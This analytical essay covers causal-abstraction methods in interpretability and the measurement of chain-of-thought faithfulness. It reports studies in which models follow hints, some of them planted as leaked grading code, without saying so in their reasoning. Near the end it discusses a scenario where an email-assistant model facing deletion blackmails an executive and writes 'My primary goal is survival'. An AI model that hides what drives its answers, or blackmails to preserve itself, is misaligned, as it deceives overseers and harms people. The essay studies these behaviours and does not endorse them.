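In the hand-built network, two silent neurons encode that a pair matches. Causal abstraction can handle this without a special theory of omissions, because P has two values and silence encodes one of them. We can copy that silence from a source whose first pair matches into a base whose first pair doesn't, and the small model predicts what should happen. Setting h₁ and h₂ to zero gives the later layers the signal for a match, even though it looks like removing the information about the first pair.

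We can treat the inactive features in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same way. Let K be a variable that is "known" when the features for known entities are active and "unknown" when they are inactive. Swapping the activations of those features between the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin prompts is then an interchange intervention on K. The small model predicts that, after the swap, Claude will answer about Batkin and apologize about Jordan.

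But someone has to propose K before the test can begin. This raises the Queen of England problem again, because countless variables could go into a small model, including whether a prompt mentions California. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026), a post in a series about choosing between circuits, likewise objects that structural causal models in general require us to pick the variables first, although in language models the meaningful units are unknown and spread over many components.

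We also have to choose the variable's values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. If we say that it pecked because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet one. We would make the same mistake with a variable whose values are "Michael Jordan" and "somebody else" if the features respond to any familiar name. We could test whether they do by using a prompt about another famous person as the source.

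### From a small model to a verdict on one output

Causal abstraction describes how a network behaves across a set of inputs. To find out what caused a particular output, we apply a definition of actual causation, such as Halpern's, to the small model.

Suppose x and y are both 1. If the swaps support a model with two duplicates, A and B are each part of the cause of y. If they support a model with a backup, A is a cause and B is not. If we use only the coarse model, X is the cause and no question about A and B arises. So we get the equations from the experiments, then apply the definition to them to decide what caused y.

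Errors in the small model carry over to the verdict. Even one that is 95% accurate may be wrong about the output we want to explain, so it is worth repeating the relevant swaps on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention on one prompt can support a claim about that run of the network, but that extending the claim to other inputs requires a structural model. A well-tested abstraction can in turn provide that model.

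### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how many explanations fit the same network. They trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and tried two strategies for finding explanations.

One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then assign a logical function to each of its parts. In one network, this yielded 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and search for an alignment between it and the network. In the same network, this yielded 159 minimal alignments with 100% accuracy for two candidate algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such alignment.

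Some of this multiplicity may be harmless. Suppose a network stores x three times and outputs 1 if at least two copies are on. Swapping any two copies scores 100%, so there are three smallest sets, but they all reflect the same redundancy. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't assume a network has one true decomposition, since the best one may depend on whether we want to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

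This reply works less well when there are competing explanations. We can compute XOR either by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking whether only the first is on or only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate variables. If both align perfectly with the same network, interchange accuracy doesn't show which variables the network relies on. XOR may exaggerate the problem, because it has only four inputs, so few swaps could expose a wrong explanation. Richer tasks allow more tests, but larger networks also have more places where a match could occur by chance.

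Testing the rest of the network can narrow the choice. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treats a candidate circuit as one component and everything else as its environment, then patches each in both directions. In its toy experiment, several circuits scored perfectly on patches to the circuit itself, but only one did best on patches to the environment. The same test would expose the duplicated bit, because B would keep y at 1 after we corrupt A. In the toy experiment, however, versions of the winning circuit with the same components but different connections all got the same score.

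### When the map does the computing

A rotation is a simple, linear map, but the general definition of abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard have an example that shows how much a more flexible one can do. Take a second network for the task with two pairs, with these two units:

- D₁ := 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0
- D₂ := 1 if the answer to the whole task is True, otherwise 0

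The output copies D₂, which works directly from the four inputs. Deleting D₁ therefore changes nothing.

We now define P as D₁, and Q as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. On every input, Q is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. To swap P, we replace its value, keep Q, and translate back into D₁ and D₂, which sets D₂ to 1 if the new P equals Q and to 0 if it doesn't. The output then agrees with the small model every time, so the accuracy is 100%.

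But the map compares P with Q during the swap, and the network has no separate step that does this. The answer depends on whether the first pair matches, but not on D₁, where the alignment places that information. No rotation of D₁ and D₂ passes all the swaps, so restricting the map to rotations excludes this alignment.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this happens very generally. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, a perfect map exists if four further assumptions hold:

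- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order.

Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a complex enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and return activations that produce the same answer.

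Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using small reversible neural networks, and tested them on the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which records whether the two names come back in the same or reverse order. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, at every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, though less well than before it, even though those models never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

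A model with random weights can't choose the right name, so it can't be relying on the order of the names to do so, and its perfect score must come from the map. Flexible maps can also erase findings about where variables are located in the model. On the task with two pairs, the variables seemed hard to manipulate by the third layer with linear maps, but flexible maps worked almost equally well in all three layers.

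Sutter and colleagues call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if we allow any map, we learn nothing from a perfect score. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they recommend balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they have no general rule for doing so.

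Linear maps can also mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already tried their rotations on networks with random weights. The rotations didn't work when the network was small, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. It is therefore worth running the same search on an untrained copy of any model we want to explain.

### How defenders of the method reply

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that a physical system implements a computation far too easily if any mapping between their states will do. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They are willing to leave that class open, because even a strange map lets us control the network perfectly in the small model's terms. They find it hard to see what more we could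 demand if we only want to explain one fixed behavior of one network.

But they deny that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation, since we nearly always want an explanation to predict cases we haven't observed. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying she compares the two relations. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should succeed with arrows too. If she fails, her way of representing sameness works only for a limited range of objects.

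The same test detects at least some of the suspicious maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. They also conclude that generalization should be crucial to causal abstraction, so the two sides are closer than the theorem suggests. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behavior on changed versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the changed version uses Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

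Researchers still disagree about how safe it is to assume linearity. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although they mention a clear case in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong.

The argument from control does not establish reliance in the sense we need. In the network with D₁ and D₂, we control the output through P only because the map rewrites D₂ each time. An engineer told that the network relies on D₁ would expect deleting it to change the output, but the output would stay the same. To claim that a network relies on a component, we therefore need to intervene directly on that component as well as find a good alignment.

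### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to report what their experiments leave undecided. They use the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. For example, if we can only look at iron filings and weigh them, a magnetized filing and an unmagnetized one are in the same class, but we can tell them apart with a magnet. Likewise, we can't distinguish a duplicate from a backup by swapping A and B together, but we can by swapping B alone.

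If ablating a circuit changes a model's behavior, that is evidence that the ablation affects behavior on the prompts tested. It doesn't yet show that the behavior could come only from that circuit. For the duplicated bit, a careful claim would be that {A, B} is the smallest set tested whose swaps have the effects predicted for x, on these inputs and with this kind of map.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also hold that a network's alignment with an algorithm doesn't guarantee that it implements that algorithm. They tackle the easier problem of deciding whether two models work the same way without specifying how either works. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then compare activations. If a variant resembles the other model about as closely as it resembles the model it came from, the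 two models get a score near 1.

They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting ones. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 models averaged only 0.13 when compared with Pythia models, while the averages within each family were at least 0.73. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

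The method still needs a reliable circuit for each model, because it assumes that changing anything outside the circuit doesn't alter how the model works. A circuit that omits a duplicate or a backup breaks that assumption. The method also measures similarity with linear maps, so it faces the same question of whether networks encode their variables linearly.

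## Redundant cues in prompts and written reasoning

Researchers can test the words in a prompt much as they test attention heads. They ask a question with and without a hint and see whether the answer changes. Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so researchers can also check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* did both. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that repeated the experiment, lists six types of hint. The user may suggest an answer, or the prompt may include an earlier turn in which the model supposedly gave it. The answer may also appear in a block of metadata, in what looks like leaked grading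 code, or in a message about unauthorized access. In the last type, a black square marks one option in each of ten sample questions and then in the real one.

The study counted only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 (29%) of 35,856 hinted runs. The share of these runs in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

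DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, nearly twice its earlier score. Young suggests some explanations: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judging may have been more lenient. Redwood Research also got a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 than the original study, but its result was close to the original when it used an older model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge the same transcripts. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the judge.

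### Answers the hint did not change

Counting only the cases where a model switches to the hinted answer leaves out those where it would have given that answer anyway. Deleting the hint doesn't change the answer in those cases, but the hint and the model's own working may each have been enough to produce it, as in overdetermination.

Suppose we add a hint to 100 questions and, as often happens when a user suggests an answer, it usually agrees with the model:

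| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer | Hinted answer | 20 | 5 |
| Hinted answer | Hinted answer | 60 | 45 |
| Another answer | Another answer | 20 | 10 |

The reasoning mentions the hint in 5 of the 20 switches (25%) and in 50 of all 80 answers that match the hint (62.5%). If the reasoning had mentioned the hint in none of the 60 cases in the middle row, the second figure would have been 6%, but the first would still have been 25%. The rate for switches therefore doesn't measure how openly the model uses a hint that agrees with its original answer.

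The larger group has a drawback, though. In some of those 60 cases, the model may have ignored the hint and solved the problem itself, so its reasoning would not have needed to mention the hint. We can't identify these cases by deleting the hint.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the distortion that such selection causes. Let A be 1 if a run has the property we are measuring and C be 1 if we count the run:

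rate among counted runs − rate among all runs = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is the average of A × C minus the average of A times the average of C. For the 80 answers that match the hint, the formula gives (5/80 − 50/80 × 20/80) / (20/80) = −0.375, which is 25% minus 62.5%.

In their own experiment, Pan and Pan examined a different selection rule, which counts only the problems a model originally solved. They edited arithmetic problems and measured how often a model's answer changed as it should. For one model, GLM-5.3, applying the rule raised this rate by 7.4 percentage points.

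We can avoid the problem by using questions that the model can't answer without the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) uses difficult math questions whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, kept only the questions a model got wrong in all ten attempts without a hint. A correct answer then shows that the model used the hint. Some of the hints were puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such hints, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint.

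This design removes one of two possible sufficient causes to test the other, so it shows how models treat hints they need, but not how they treat hints that confirm what they would have said anyway. METR also had to write an unusual prompt to make the models use the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

### When answers vary by chance

A model can switch its answer even when the hint made no difference. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

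Redwood Research tested 30 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that all still sometimes follow hints. The models' reasoning acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. But a correct hint can cause a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, and the model might have got it right on a second try without the hint. When Redwood Research asked these questions again without a hint, for five attempts in all, the models solved about 41% at least once. Leaving those questions out reduced the gap to 19 points. The Anthropic study corrected for chance, but it assumed that accidental switches spread evenly over the answer options, when they actually favor the correct answer.

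Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found the same issue in two small models. They collected math problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one, and where the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint. When the models tried once more without the hint, they solved 59% of these problems.

Switches can be misleading because a model may change its answer between runs even without a hint. Suppose a model chooses option B 40% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. If we run it once each way, the chance that it switches to B when the hint is added is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If neither run had a hint, the chance would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, so we would expect two-thirds of the switches without any hint.

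For sampled text, it is better to measure the effect as a change in probability:

effect of the hint = P(answer with the hint) − P(answer without the hint)

Here the effect is 20 percentage points. We have to run each prompt many times to estimate it. This measure can also detect the effect of a hint that agrees with the model's usual answer. If the hint raises the probability of that answer from 90% to 98%, most pairs of runs will show no switch, but several hundred runs of each prompt should reveal the difference.

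We can't tell from a change in probability whether the hint caused a particular answer. Out of 100 hinted runs, we expect 60 to choose B. If the hint never stops the model from choosing B, 40 of these would have chosen B anyway and the hint caused the other 20, but we can't tell which 20. We could repeat a run without the hint, using the same random numbers. But once one word differs, the remaining random numbers apply to different text, so the result depends partly on how we match up the two runs.

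Young avoided most of this difficulty by having the models always choose the most probable token. That makes a switch much better evidence of dependence, but the test covers only one of the many responses a model might normally give.

### Deleted ideas that return

Researchers also test individual reasoning steps, commonly by deleting one at a time and scoring how much the probability of the final answer changes. They expect a larger change when the reasoning is genuine. Angdembay and colleagues compared this score with human judgments and found the opposite. Among correct answers, the score averaged 0.230 for reasoning that people had judged faithful and 0.405 for reasoning they had judged to be an after-the-fact justification. A plausible reason is that a model that really solved the problem can work out the missing step again.

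Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write a replacement instead of leaving a gap:

1. Cut off the reasoning just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Cut it off just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning to the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

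They measure the difference between the two sets as

importance = sum over answers of p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability of an answer without the sentence and q its probability with the sentence. Suppose the model answers 19 half of the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it, and otherwise answers 20. The importance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A sentence that makes no difference scores zero.

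In one case, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of a correct final answer rose sharply. Across 20 solutions to ten math problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were generally more important than calculations.

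The third step checks only the sentence that replaces the original, so it can miss the same idea returning later in other words. This often happens because the question and the earlier reasoning that led to the idea are still in the context. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences may be overdetermined in this way.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove the idea each time it reappears. They find the closest match to it in the new text. If the match is similar enough to the original, they cut the reasoning off there and resample again. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then recalculate its importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears.

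They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is about to have it wiped. Other emails reveal that he is having an affair, and in some responses the model blackmails him. In four models, statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had higher importance. Before the adjustment, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

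### How far the comparison with backups goes

An idea that reappears after it is deleted resembles a backup component in preemption, and keeping it out of the rest of the text is like freezing that component.

Unlike a backup assassin, who shoots whenever the first one doesn't, a deleted idea returns in only some continuations, and its return may make blackmail only somewhat more likely. The original sentence also may not have been preventing the later one, since models often repeat themselves. To find out, we can leave the original in place and see how often the idea comes up again. If it comes up as often as it does after the deletion, the two statements are more like duplicates than like a primary cause and its backup.

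Keeping only the continuations that never express the idea selects among runs that may differ in other ways, so it is also not quite the same as freezing a component. Suppose that 50 of 100 continuations are cautious, never express the idea and never end in blackmail. The other 50 all end in blackmail, and 45 of them express the idea. If we keep only the continuations without the idea, 55 remain, of which 5 end in blackmail. The blackmail rate falls from 50% to 9%, even if the idea has no effect.

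This kind of selection could exaggerate the importance of plans, since a model that is going to blackmail someone usually writes down the plan first. It is a less plausible explanation for the tiny effect of statements about survival, because it would make those statements look more important. Macar and colleagues still call the survival result suggestive rather than definitive, because a model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside it.

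### Hints that act through the reasoning

A hint can also influence the reasoning without appearing in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Among 16 sampled Gemma 3 4B responses that followed a professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one mentioned the suggestion was close to 90%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 16 independent responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time even if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint.

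Macar and colleagues tested the influence more directly, with a method they compare to activation patching. They chose 40 questions on which a hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 points. For each question, they took a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, then its first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as they copied more sentences, with no jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many small decisions.

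The gradual rise doesn't prove this by itself, because Macar and colleagues selected responses that ended in the hinted answer. A response that reached the same answer by chance, without a hint, would also make that answer more likely as we copied more of it. A fairer test would copy randomly chosen hinted responses, whatever their answers, and compare the results with those for unhinted ones. Some of their evidence doesn't depend on this selection. Across all their responses, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

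When a hint affects the answer through the written reasoning, the result of deleting it depends on whether we keep that reasoning. If we delete the hint and let the model reason afresh, we measure the hint's total effect. Keeping the original reasoning measures only the direct effect, which may be close to zero even when the hint shaped every step.

### Which kind of reliance each test supports

These tests support different readings of "the model relied on the hint":

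| Test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| One run with the hint and one without, always choosing the most probable token | This answer depended on the hint |
| Many sampled runs with and without the hint | The hint changes the probability of the answer to this question |
| The same comparison averaged over many questions | The hint affects answers across this set |
| Questions the model never solves without help | The model would fail on these questions without the hint |
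| Resampling from a chosen sentence | The sentence changes the probability of the answer, given the text before it |
| Copying randomly chosen hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint | The hint can affect answers through the reasoning |

A model's written reasoning can leave out a hint that affected its answer or mention one that didn't, so how often the reasoning mentions a hint doesn't measure how often the model uses it.

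We can miss a redundant hint even with many runs. If the model gives the hinted answer every time, with or without the hint, the change in probability is zero, although the hint might have been enough by itself. We could test whether it is enough by making the question harder until the model can't solve it without the hint. But that would show only that the hint is sufficient on the harder question, not that the model used it on the original one.
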